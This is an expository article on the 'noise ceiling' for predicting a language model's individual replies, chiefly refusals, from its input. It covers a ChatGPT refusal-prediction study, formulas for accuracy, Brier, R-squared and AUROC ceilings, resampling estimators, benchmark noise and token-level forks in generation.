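# The noise ceiling on predicting a language model's individual replies from its input

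## What is being predicted, and what a noise ceiling is

A noise ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach on a task with a given set of information. If the outcome depends partly on chance, the ceiling is below a perfect score, and neither better methods nor more training data can raise a predictor's score above it. Neuroscientists developed the idea for brain recordings. It also applies to language models because a chatbot may answer a question one time and refuse the same question another time.

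In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) tried to predict which questions ChatGPT would refuse. They labelled 1,706 of its replies by hand and trained a classifier to recognise a refusal from the text of the reply. They used that classifier to label ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, a mixture of sincere questions and "insincere" ones that people post to shock or to air an opinion. They then trained a second classifier on these machine-labelled questions to predict, from the question alone, whether ChatGPT would refuse it. They tested this classifier on 985 Quora questions whose replies they had labelled by hand.

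They tried three kinds of classifier on both tasks. BERT is a neural network from Google that reads text in context. Logistic regression and random forests are older statistical methods, which here worked from counts of words and short phrases.

| Classifier | Predicting a refusal from the question | Recognising a refusal from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.9% | 96.5% |
| Logistic regression | 73.9% | 90.6% |
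| Random forest | 72.2% | 86.7% |
| Always guessing "complied" | about 69% | about 62% |

The bottom row is not in the paper but follows from its counts. ChatGPT complied with 93% of 400 sincere questions and 53% of 600 insincere ones, which makes 372 and 318, or 690 out of 1,000. Always guessing "complied" without reading the question would therefore have been right about 69% of the time. BERT reduced the error rate from about 31% to 24%, a real gain but a much smaller one than "76% accuracy" suggests. The two columns also come from different test sets, so the 20-point gap between them is only a rough measure of how much harder prediction is than recognition.

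Refusals were easy to recognize partly because ChatGPT used set phrases, and "sorry", "cannot" and "AI language model" were strong signs of one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, reports that 72% of 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were identical, while newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Questions never had set wording that showed whether ChatGPT would refuse them. For example, it refused a sincere question about how destructive the biggest possible nuclear bomb would be, but answered the insincere "Does America really exist?"

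A predictor's score always depends on how researchers choose to classify the replies. Reuter and Schulze found a continuum between compliance and refusal, sorted the replies into eight types, and then merged six of those types into two. They counted a reply as a refusal if ChatGPT disavowed an answer and then gave it anyway, or if it answered a different, more acceptable question. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) similarly merges four types of reply into two.

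Reuter and Schulze expected a ceiling on how accurately ChatGPT's replies could be predicted from the question, because OpenAI deliberately adds randomness to them. They doubted that they had reached this ceiling, but did not measure it.

### How one input leads to many possible replies

The subject model is the language model whose replies someone wants to predict, which in this study was ChatGPT. The predictor is a separate classifier or regression model that predicts one outcome of the subject model. An instance is one prompt, in one context, with one reply.

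The subject model's input includes the latest message, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the earlier turns of the conversation, and any retrieved or saved text that the software adds. The model processes all of this as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the final hidden state encodes the whole context, and the model converts it into one score for every token in its vocabulary.

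A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a simplified example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three words. "Cat" scores 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, these scores become probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%, and the software draws one word at random with those probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 86% (the paper rounds this up to 90%), and at 2 it falls to about 50%. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token.

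The software appends the drawn token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. An early draw therefore changes the odds of the tokens that follow. If the first few words happen to be an apology, a refusal becomes much more likely, even though a different draw at the same point could have started an ordinary answer.

A full input determines the probability of each possible reply. These probabilities make up the response distribution, and a user receives one draw from it. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of refusing a borderline question. Even the best yes-or-no guess, that it complied, will be wrong in about 30% of many draws.

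The ceiling depends on how often the draws differ in the outcome being predicted, so a high temperature does not by itself mean a low ceiling. A subject model might word its refusal of some request in a hundred different ways and never comply. Whether it complies would then be trivially easy to predict, even though its exact text would be very hard to predict.

An outsider also may not know how random the draw is. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes methods that choose the temperature separately for each prompt, or even each token.

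### Predicting before the reply and after it

The two columns of the table above are different kinds of problem. Prompt-side prediction happens before any of the reply's random draws, so whatever uncertainty they create about the outcome limits how accurate the predictor can be. Reply-side prediction starts from the finished text, which already shows the result of those draws.

For refusals, that makes the reply-side task little more than labelling. Other reply-side tasks are harder because they involve predicting something the text doesn't show directly, such as whether an answer is right. If a factual question has one correct answer, a given reply is either right or wrong, and a predictor with access to the correct answer would score perfectly at any temperature. Sampling can't explain why a real reply-side predictor does worse, because the predictor is given the reply that was sampled.

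The ceiling can still be low for a predictor that uses little information. Many predictors use only surface features, which are properties a program can read directly from the text, such as length, keywords, word counts and punctuation. If a right answer and a wrong one match on all of these features, as they can, no predictor limited to them could tell the two apart, though a person who knew the subject easily would.

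Researchers also train predictors on the subject model's hidden states. A simple predictor of this kind is called a probe, and it can use hidden states from the prompt or from the reply. The model computes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt before it samples any of the reply. A hidden state from halfway through the reply already reflects half of the sampling draws, so a probe that uses it has an easier task, and its score should not be compared directly with the score of a predictor that uses only the prompt.

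### Where the term comes from

Sahani and Linden faced a similar problem with rodents in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?* (2002). They played minute-long sequences of random chords to anaesthetised mice and rats, repeating each sequence ten or twenty times, and recorded from the auditory cortex. The neural response varied between repetitions even though the sound was identical. A model that predicts the response from the sound can capture only the part that recurs, so they estimated the size of that part from the repetitions and judged the models against it. The standard kind of model accounted for no more than 40% of it. The same models would have scored even lower against the total variation, because that includes noise that no model could predict from the sound.

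Sahani and Linden left open whether the variation reflected meaningful changes in the animal's internal state or pure chance. They argued that either way, it had to count as noise for anyone predicting from the sound alone. So "noise" in this literature means any variation the chosen inputs cannot account for, even if it isn't random.

"Noise ceiling" is now a routine term in brain research. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the upper bound on how well any model can predict a noisy recording, and shows that this bound is hard to estimate. The usual methods compare repeated trials, but a person's internal state changes between trials, and many experiments use different people in place of repetitions. One common estimator puts the ceiling too low when the response to the stimulus itself varies from trial to trial. Maier and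 colleagues treat perfectly identical trials as an idealisation that experiments on a single subject can only approach.

Repeated measurement is much easier with language models, because a researcher can submit the same full input a thousand times, each time in a fresh context that contains nothing from the earlier runs. This is called resampling, and the variation in replies under fixed settings is sampling noise.

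In machine learning, nearly the same limit is called the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines it as the best achievable error rate for a given distribution of data. When the score is accuracy, the noise ceiling is 100% minus the Bayes error. Other scores have different ceilings, but these depend on the same underlying probabilities.

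Ushio and colleagues describe a case in which researchers estimated the Bayes error for a set of images from about 50 human labels per image. The estimate was higher than the error of an actual image classifier, which is impossible if the Bayes error is the true minimum. The people who gave the repeated labels saw shrunken copies of the images, whereas the original labels were made before the images were shrunk. Repeated answers give the right limit only if they are collected under the same conditions as the outcomes in the test.

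### Three reasons for falling short

A predictor can miss a perfect score because the outcome is random, because the predictor lacks information about the instance, or because it has learned badly. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction, separating errors in the model from influences the model omits, such as attention, and from physiological and measurement noise. Omitted influences are hard to separate from noise in a brain scanner, since attention wanders between repetitions, but holding a language model's full input fixed separates them almost by definition.

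Randomness is the variation in outcome that remains when the full input and the settings stay the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare this sort of uncertainty to a coin toss, where even the best model can offer only probabilities. They make an exception for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle. A similar exception applies to language models, because the software usually makes its random draws with a pseudorandom number generator, and anyone who had the generator's seed could in principle work out the result. Ordinary predictors don't have the seed, so in practice they can't remove this part of the error.

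A predictor cannot distinguish randomness from the effects of information it lacks. If two users send the same message and the model refuses one of them, a predictor that receives only the message cannot tell whether a random draw or a different system prompt made the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of data overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the uncertainty that seemed irreducible came from the missing feature.

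*Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (Snoek, Jack and colleagues, 2023) tested seven theories of which facial movements signal which emotion. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The theories averaged 0.68, and the noise ceiling was 0.88. The ceiling was below 1 because different people gave different labels to the same facial movements, and a theory that takes only the movements as input can't predict those differences. Snoek and colleagues suggest adding facts about the viewer, such as age or sex, to the input. This would raise the ceiling, because differences between people are not chance.

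Each set of information has its own ceiling. A predictor given the full input has a ceiling at least as high as one given only the latest message, which has a ceiling at least as high as one given only the message's surface features. The subject model computes its hidden states from the full input, so before the reply begins they contain only information that an unlimited predictor could work out from that input and the model itself. They are useful to a real predictor because the subject model has already done that computation.

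Extra information helps prediction on average, but it can make a single case less certain. *JUCAL* (2026) gives an example from property sales. A sale looks almost impossible from the features recorded so far, but learning that the flat is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability towards one half. Similarly, learning the system prompt could make the reply to a harmless-looking prompt a toss-up.

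Bad learning covers everything else. The predictor may be of too simple a type to express the true pattern, or it may have had too few examples. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, adds the case where there are plenty of examples but they are the wrong kind. In Young's construction, a hidden coin toss determines the answer to one type of question, and all the training data come from another type, which the toss doesn't affect. More data of that type would not help the predictor learn the result of the toss, but a single example of the first type would reveal it. Young uses this to challenge the common definition of "epistemic" uncertainty (the kind due to ignorance) as whatever more data can remove. The refusal study has a mild version of this problem. Reuter and Schulze kept their 700 prompts about political figures, mostly requests for poems, out of the training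 data for the question classifier, because so few templates would have given words like "statue" too much weight. That was sensible, but more Quora questions would probably not have taught the classifier much about requests for poems.

Of the three possible causes of BERT's 24% error rate on the Quora questions, missing context probably explains little, since ChatGPT received the questions through its programming interface and not in the middle of long conversations. Bad learning is a strong candidate, because the training labels came from a classifier that itself made mistakes, 10,000 questions is a small sample of what people might ask, and changing a single word could turn compliance into refusal. The three classifiers scored within four points of one another, which could mean that they were near the ceiling, but could equally be because they all learned from the same questions and the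 same imperfect labels.

The share due to randomness is unknown because Reuter and Schulze did not measure how ChatGPT's replies to the same question varied. To address this, they proposed submitting each prompt several times and training classifiers to predict the likelihood of a refusal instead of a yes or a no.

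## How to calculate the ceiling

To calculate the ceiling for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the subject model refuses, a researcher needs the probability p of a "yes" for each input. Let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. An ideal predictor would know p for every input but not y, so the ceiling depends on how p varies across inputs and on which score the researcher uses.

Suppose a model receives three groups of prompts. Safe prompts make up 70%, and the model refuses each with probability 0.02. Borderline prompts make up 20%, and it refuses each with probability 0.5. The remaining 10% are dangerous, and it refuses each with probability 0.95. Overall, it refuses 20.9% of the time.

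### Accuracy

For a single input, the guess "refused" is right with probability p and the guess "answered" with probability 1 − p. The ideal predictor chooses whichever is more likely, so its accuracy is the average of the larger probability:

highest accuracy = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

E[…] means the average over inputs. In the example, the ceiling is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 88.1%. The Bayes error is the average of the smaller probability, E[min(p, 1 − p)], which here is 11.9%. Borderline prompts account for 10 of those 11.9 percentage points.

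Always guessing "answered" gives 79.1% accuracy, so the ideal predictor gains only nine points by reading the prompts. A predictor with 85% accuracy scores about six points above the constant guess, which is about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

### Brier score and R-squared

Accuracy ignores confidence, so a predictor that gives a refusal a 51% chance gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability, q, and the outcome, so lower is better. For an input with refusal probability p, the expected squared gap is

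E[(y − q)²] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the predictor's own mistake, and it disappears when q equals p. The first term is the variance of a single yes-or-no draw, which is zero for a certain outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a coin toss. The ideal predictor therefore scores

lowest Brier score = E[p(1 − p)]

This is 0.068 in the example, compared with 0.165 for a predictor that gives every prompt a 20.9% chance of refusal.

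R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that a predictor accounts for. Its ceiling comes from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the outcomes into two parts:

Var(y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) measures how much the refusal probability differs from one input to another. The other part is the variation between replies to the same input, which no predictor can account for before the reply begins. Hence

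highest R-squared = Var(p) / Var(y)

In the example, this is 0.097 / 0.165, or 0.59. Even a predictor that output every refusal probability exactly would leave 41% of the variance unexplained.

Some fields report correlations instead, and the highest possible correlation is the square root of this figure, 0.77. The two ceilings are easy to confuse because the correlation between two separate replies to the same prompts is Var(p)/Var(y), which is the R-squared ceiling. Maier and colleagues describe a common form of this mistake in brain research, where people treat the correlation between repeated recordings as the highest correlation a model could reach. In the refusal example, that mistake would put the limit at 0.59, and a predictor with a correlation of 0.70 would seem to exceed it.

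### AUROC

AUROC depends only on how a predictor ranks the inputs. Take any two inputs with refusal probabilities p and p′, where p is larger. The model refuses only the one with the larger probability with chance p(1 − p′), and only the other with chance p′(1 − p). The difference between these chances is p − p′, which is positive, so it is always better to rank the input with the larger p higher. Ranking on p therefore gives the highest AUROC, and averaging over all pairs gives its value:

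highest AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4r(1 − r))

Here r is the overall refusal rate, and E|p − p′| is the average gap between the refusal probabilities of two inputs picked at random. In the example, the average gap is 0.283 and the ceiling is 0.93.

The same ideal predictor has an AUROC of 0.93 but an R-squared of only 0.59. AUROC compares a refused prompt with an answered one, and in about four-fifths of such pairs the answered prompt is safe and the refused one is borderline or dangerous. The ideal predictor ranks all of those pairs correctly. The outcomes of borderline prompts are still unpredictable, but this affects a ranking less than a forecast.

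If p is instead uniform between 0 and 1, so that every refusal probability is equally common, the ceilings are 75% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.83 and an R-squared of one third. A researcher whose predictor reached those scores might keep looking for a better one if they didn't know the ceilings, even though no predictor could do better without more information.

### More than two outcomes, and Fano's inequality

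If researchers sort replies into several types, the highest accuracy is the average probability of the most likely type. Sometimes they know only the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: it is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns entropy into a minimum error rate:

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

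H is the entropy of the outcome for one input, K is the number of possible outcomes, e is the predictor's error rate, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. When H is large, a small e cannot satisfy the inequality, so the smallest e that satisfies it is a lower bound on the error rate.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) applies Fano's inequality to the emotions that people see in online comments. With only two outcomes, the last term is zero and the minimum error is exactly min(p, 1 − p), the same answer as the accuracy formula gives. With more outcomes, the inequality usually overstates the accuracy a predictor could achieve. Suppose a model can reply in four ways but always uses one of two, each half the time. The entropy is 1 bit and the best guess is wrong half the time, yet Fano's inequality gives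 a minimum error of only 19%. The minimum is this low because a model that replied in one way 81% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other three would also have an entropy of 1 bit.

Averaging the entropy over inputs before applying the inequality loosens the bound further. In the refusal example, the average entropy is 0.33 bits, which gives a minimum error of 6% and an accuracy ceiling of 94%, well above the true ceiling of 88.1%. Inoshita avoids this by calculating the bound separately for each comment. A researcher who has the probabilities should use the exact formula, but entropy is still the right floor for log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome.

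### Every ceiling belongs to a set of information

The formulas also work for a predictor that receives only part of the input. In that case, p is the average refusal probability over all inputs that share that part.

If a predictor's features cannot distinguish safe prompts from borderline ones, the two form a single group that makes up 90% of the total and has a refusal probability of about 0.127. The accuracy ceiling stays at 88.1%, because the best guess for the merged group is "answered", and either guess was equally good for the borderline prompts. However, the R-squared ceiling falls from 0.59 to 0.37 and the AUROC ceiling from 0.93 to 0.72, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss the value of the lost information.

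Giving a predictor more information cannot lower the ceiling, because an ideal predictor could ignore the addition. The ceiling therefore stays the same or rises at each step from surface features to the full prompt, then the full input, then the full input plus the first tokens of the reply.

The table continues the example. It assumes that users send the prompts with no system prompt or earlier turns, so the full prompt is the full input. The last row assumes that the first few tokens nearly determine the outcome for borderline prompts, giving half of them a refusal probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. It also assumes that these tokens add no information about the other groups.

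| Information | Accuracy | Brier score | R-squared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 0.165 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Surface features that merge safe and borderline prompts | 88.1% | 0.104 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Full prompt, here also the full input | 88.1% | 0.068 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Full input and first tokens of the reply | 97.1% | 0.028 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Context could have produced the same improvement. If half of the borderline prompts went to services whose system prompts forbid the topic, giving the predictor the system prompt would raise the ceiling in the same way. A statement such as "refusals are at most 88% predictable" therefore means little unless the predictor's inputs are specified.

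Some ceilings apply to predictions of a single number. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) calculated one in *Vision Is Not Overhead* for speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster. A small "drafter" model proposes a run of tokens, and the main model checks them all at once and keeps those before the first one that differs from its own choice. Lee and colleagues wanted to predict how many drafted tokens the main model would accept in each round, using only the entropy of its next-token probabilities at the start of the round.

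Their formula had an R-squared of only 0.097 when the model was captioning images, but the ceiling was also low. To estimate the ceiling, they sorted the rounds into 50 bins by entropy and calculated how much of the total variance lay between the bins. This is roughly the most that any predictor using entropy alone could explain.

| Task | R-squared of the formula | Ceiling for entropy alone | Share of ceiling reached |
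|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning images | 0.097 | 0.110 | 89% |
| Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | 0.091 | 0.144 | 63% |
| Questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) | 0.074 | 0.188 | 39% |

The formula is therefore close to the best possible for captions but could improve much more on documents, even though the raw scores are similar. The ceilings are low because the length of an accepted run varies widely even between rounds with the same entropy. If every token had the same chance of a match and runs could go on indefinitely, runs with an average length of μ would have a variance of μ(1 + μ), which exceeds μ². Averages over many rounds are far more predictable. Curves fitted to the averages of ten entropy groups explained at least 96% of the variation between those averages.

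The unexplained variation in this experiment came from factors that entropy leaves out, including the text, the image and the drafter's weaknesses. None of it came from random sampling, because the main model always chose its most probable token. A predictor that used these factors could exceed all three ceilings.

The ceilings are probably also slightly too high. The lowest-entropy tenth of DocVQA rounds contained 122 rounds, which suggests about 1,220 in total, or 24 per bin if the bins were equal in size. Averages of 24 rounds differ somewhat by chance, which alone would add about 0.03 to the DocVQA ceiling unless Lee and colleagues corrected for it. The same problem affects estimates from repeated replies.

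### Estimating the ceiling by resampling

The share of resampled replies that are refusals is an estimate of p. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed this type of estimate for classification tasks in general in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* They average the smaller of the two estimated probabilities over all inputs, which estimates the Bayes error without training a classifier or looking at the inputs. According to their error bound, if the probabilities were exact, the estimate from a random sample of 1,000 inputs would be within about two percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

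The ceiling applies to a predictor that knows everything held fixed during resampling. Repeating a prompt with the same system prompt and earlier turns gives the ceiling for a predictor that sees the full input. To find the ceiling for a predictor that sees only the prompt, a researcher would have to draw a new system prompt and earlier turns from real use for each repetition.

The estimated accuracy ceiling is too high when each prompt is repeated only a few times. Suppose a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, and a researcher collects five replies. One outcome must occur at least three times, so the majority share is at least 60% and averages 69%. This makes the prompt look fairly predictable, even though nobody could predict its replies better than chance.

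| Replies per prompt | Average majority share for a prompt with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 50 | 56% |
| 100 | 54% |

In the three-group example, five replies per prompt would give an estimated ceiling of about 91.9% instead of 88.1%, and almost all of the excess would come from the borderline prompts. Adding more prompts would not reduce this error, because it has the same direction for each prompt and so does not average out.

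Ushio and colleagues proved that, on average, this estimate of the Bayes error is never too high, so the accuracy ceiling is never too low. With m replies per input, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for inputs with p well away from 0.5, but only in proportion to 1/√m for inputs with p close to 0.5. For the set of images with about 50 human labels each, the older bound on the bias, from Ishida and colleagues, was 0.557, which is useless because a Bayes error cannot exceed 0.5. The new bound was 0.00276. It was this tight because an existing classifier made errors on only 0.05% of the images, which showed that very few could be ambiguous. Researchers could not expect such a tight bound for a set of prompts that includes many borderline requests.

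Ishida and colleagues showed that the bias disappears if the researcher knows which outcome is more likely for each input, because the researcher no longer has to pick the larger share from noisy data. Without that knowledge, the researcher can choose the likelier outcome from half of the replies and count how often it occurs in the other half. Choosing the less likely outcome lowers the estimate, so on average this split method can underestimate the accuracy ceiling but not overestimate it. Together, the simple and split methods bracket the ceiling. With ten replies per prompt in the three-group example, the simple method gives about 90.6% and the split method about 88.1%. The split method is accurate here because both outcomes are equally likely on the borderline prompts, so choosing either one gives the same expected accuracy. Its estimate would be too low if many prompts had a refusal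 probability of 0.6.

The Brier score and R-squared are easier to estimate. Two replies to the same input differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so half of the observed disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of the lowest Brier score. Two replies per prompt are enough if there are many prompts. For R-squared, the simple estimate is too high because the observed refusal shares vary by chance as well as through real differences in p. With m replies per prompt, their variance is

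Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / m

In the example, five replies per prompt would give an R-squared ceiling of 0.67 instead of 0.59. Subtracting an estimate of the second term corrects this overestimate.

Using a trained predictor's probabilities in place of p avoids resampling, but Ushio and colleagues show that this can give the wrong ceiling even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that the model refuses 30% of the inputs to which the predictor gives a 30% chance of refusal. A predictor that gave every prompt in the example a 20.9% chance would be perfectly calibrated, and the accuracy formula would give a ceiling of 79.1%. That is correct for a predictor with no information about the prompt, but not for one that can read it. Ushio and colleagues show that if the scores rank the inputs in the right order, isotonic calibration, which fits the best non-decreasing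 curve from scores to outcomes, gives an estimate that approaches the true Bayes error as the data grow. This is a strong condition, since a predictor of refusals that ranked every input correctly would already have the highest possible AUROC.

### How accurate the estimators are

Maier and colleagues derived formulas for the main estimators used in brain research and tested them on simulated recordings with a known ceiling. One estimator correlates each trial with the average of all the other trials. Under identical conditions, it underestimates the ceiling because that average is noisy. Another includes the trial in the average and usually overestimates the ceiling, because it partly compares the trial with itself. The majority share is too high for a similar reason, since it uses the same replies to identify the majority and to measure its size.

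They also found that noise shared between trials raises every estimate, because the estimators count it as part of the response to the stimulus. The same problem could arise with a language model if the service returned a saved copy of an earlier reply or used the same random seed each time. The repeated replies would then match, and a borderline prompt would look perfectly predictable. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance as a range, from its raw score to its score divided by that bound.

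The choice of estimator can matter a lot when there are few repetitions, as Inoshita's results show. The main dataset, GoEmotions, averages 3.4 human labels per comment. A public classifier that sorted the comments into seven emotion categories disagreed with a randomly chosen person's label 38.8% of the time. Applying the formula directly to the observed labels gave a minimum possible error of 25.8%, while a Bayesian method designed for small samples gave 39.1%, slightly more than the classifier's actual error. Depending on the estimator and how it allowed for careless labelling, the estimated share of the classifier's errors that no classifier could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%.

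Inoshita treats any result above 100% as a warning that the ceiling or the test is wrong, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance. The only claim that passed all the study's checks was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. The estimate is uncertain largely because each comment had only three or four labels.

### Sampling noise in benchmark scores

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the law of total variance to tests of language models. If p is the probability that a model answers a given question correctly, the total variance in whether answers are correct is the sum of E[p(1 − p)], which Wang calls the prediction variance, and Var(p), which Wang calls the data variance. Wang calls the corresponding standard errors prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because the model gives different answers to the same question,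 and data noise arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions, some of them harder than others. The data variance divided by the total variance is the R-squared ceiling for predicting from the question whether a single answer will be correct.

Wang mainly wants to determine whether one model is really better than another, so most of the measurements compare two models on the same questions. In these comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, prediction noise was about twice as large, based on about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it was about six times as large for two training runs that started from the same model.

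These ratios do not give the ceiling for predicting a single model's answers. Subtracting one model's result from another's removes the difficulty that both models share, and a predictor would use that difficulty. For example, a question that almost every model gets wrong adds little data noise to a comparison, but its outcome is very easy to predict.

A different part of Wang's work does imply a ceiling for a single model. Wang found that a model's probabilities of answering correctly roughly follow a Beta(a, 1 − a) distribution across questions, where a is the model's average accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, with many questions near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. Under this distribution, the variance between questions is exactly half of the total for any a, so the R-squared ceiling would be 0.5, though Wang does not discuss predictors. For a model that is right half the time, the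 accuracy ceiling would be about 82% and the AUROC ceiling about 0.91.

Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, are consistent with this. For two models that each solve about half the problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6 percentage points when they are not compared question by question. Averaging many answers to each question reduces it to about 4 points. Variance is the square of the standard error, so averaging removes roughly half of the variance, and the part removed is prediction noise.

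The figure of 0.5 is only a rough guide. Wang fitted the curve to groups of models with similar accuracy and found that better models have more questions that they almost always or almost never answer correctly, which would raise the ceiling. The ceiling would be lower on multiple-choice tests where a model does little better than guess, because every question then has about the same chance of a correct answer. The balance between data noise and prediction noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

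Wang also tested how well a few repetitions can separate the two kinds of noise, by drawing five answers per question from the 1,000 available for MATH500. Without the correction for small samples, the estimated data variance between two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Keeping the result for each question also makes estimates of prediction noise more precise. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, estimates based only on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates that calculated the variance within each question and then averaged.

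Wang's data cover only whether answers are correct. Refusal probabilities could follow a very different curve, so calculating their ceiling requires repeated replies to the same requests.

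## Random sampling of the reply

Sampling noise limits a predictor even when it receives the full input, because the software draws the reply's tokens at random. The amount of noise depends on the temperature and on how close the competing replies are in probability, and it varies a lot between outcomes.

### From scores to a drawn token

Suppose a model's reply has only two plausible openings. One begins a refusal and has a score of 2.0, and the other begins an answer and has a score of 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%. The software then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the refusal if the number is below 0.73.

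Only the gap between the two scores matters, so the formula reduces to

probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

If the opening determines whether the model refuses, the best guess for this prompt is "refused", which is right as often as the model refuses. The probabilities in the table are therefore also the accuracy ceilings for single prompts with these gaps.

| Temperature | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1.0 | Gap of 3.0 |
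|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 81% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When two openings to a reply are nearly equally likely, lowering the temperature does little to make the choice between them predictable. The odds are still close to even at a temperature of 0.3, and the choice becomes predictable only near zero, where the model always picks the slightly more likely opening.

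A lower temperature can make a model's reply to a prompt less predictable. Suppose the most probable opening is "Sure", with a score of 1.0, and three different refusal openings score 0.5 each. At a temperature of 1, the three refusals together have a probability of 65%. This falls to 52% at a temperature of 0.5, 36% at 0.3 and 0% at zero. The accuracy ceiling for this prompt therefore drops from 65% to 52% before it rises to 100%, and the best guess switches from "refused" to "answered" between temperatures of 0.5 and 0.3. A predictor trained on a model's replies at one temperature can therefore be wrong about the same model at another.

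### How one token can commit the rest of the reply

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how much single tokens affect the final answers of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They started from one reply to each question. At each position in that reply, they substituted each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and let the model finish the reply 30 times per substitution. A second model extracted the final answers, which showed how likely each answer was at each position. Analysing one reply used about a million tokens, so they tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

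For one question, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the reply, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer. At the 34th token the model began to write "Mia Sara", an actress born on that day in 1967, and from then on it was almost certain to give her as its final answer. If it had sampled "Robin" instead, the distribution of final answers would have been completely different.

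A statistical test detected at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63% of replies to a letter-joining puzzle, 43% of replies to general multiple-choice questions, and between 27% and 32% of replies to mathematics problems and multi-step factual questions. It detected one in 7% of short stories with a choice of two endings, and in none of the replies to a simple coin-flip puzzle. These percentages are rough because each task had only 30 questions.

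Some of the decisive tokens looked trivial. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from a small Llama model that always took its most probable token. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its sum. When the researchers weakened the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the answer right.

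A model can be unsure of the next token without being at a fork, though. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that the model is often unsure between wordings that mean the same, such as "company" and "company's", so the reliable test is to finish the reply several times from each alternative. Uncertain tokens may be a better guide to forks in mathematics. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch, found that 83% of its branching points on a set of competition problems came during or right after a key step, for example in the middle of an equation.

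With only 30 completions per token, some apparent changes in the odds are estimation errors. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 completions per position for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for two of them, using two models with 8 billion parameters. The odds of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly along most of the reply, and changed sharply at a few forks. The remaining jitter shrank with the square root of the number of completions, as it should if it came only from the limited sample. The replies were short and the outcomes were multiple-choice letters, so forks may behave differently in long or open-ended replies.

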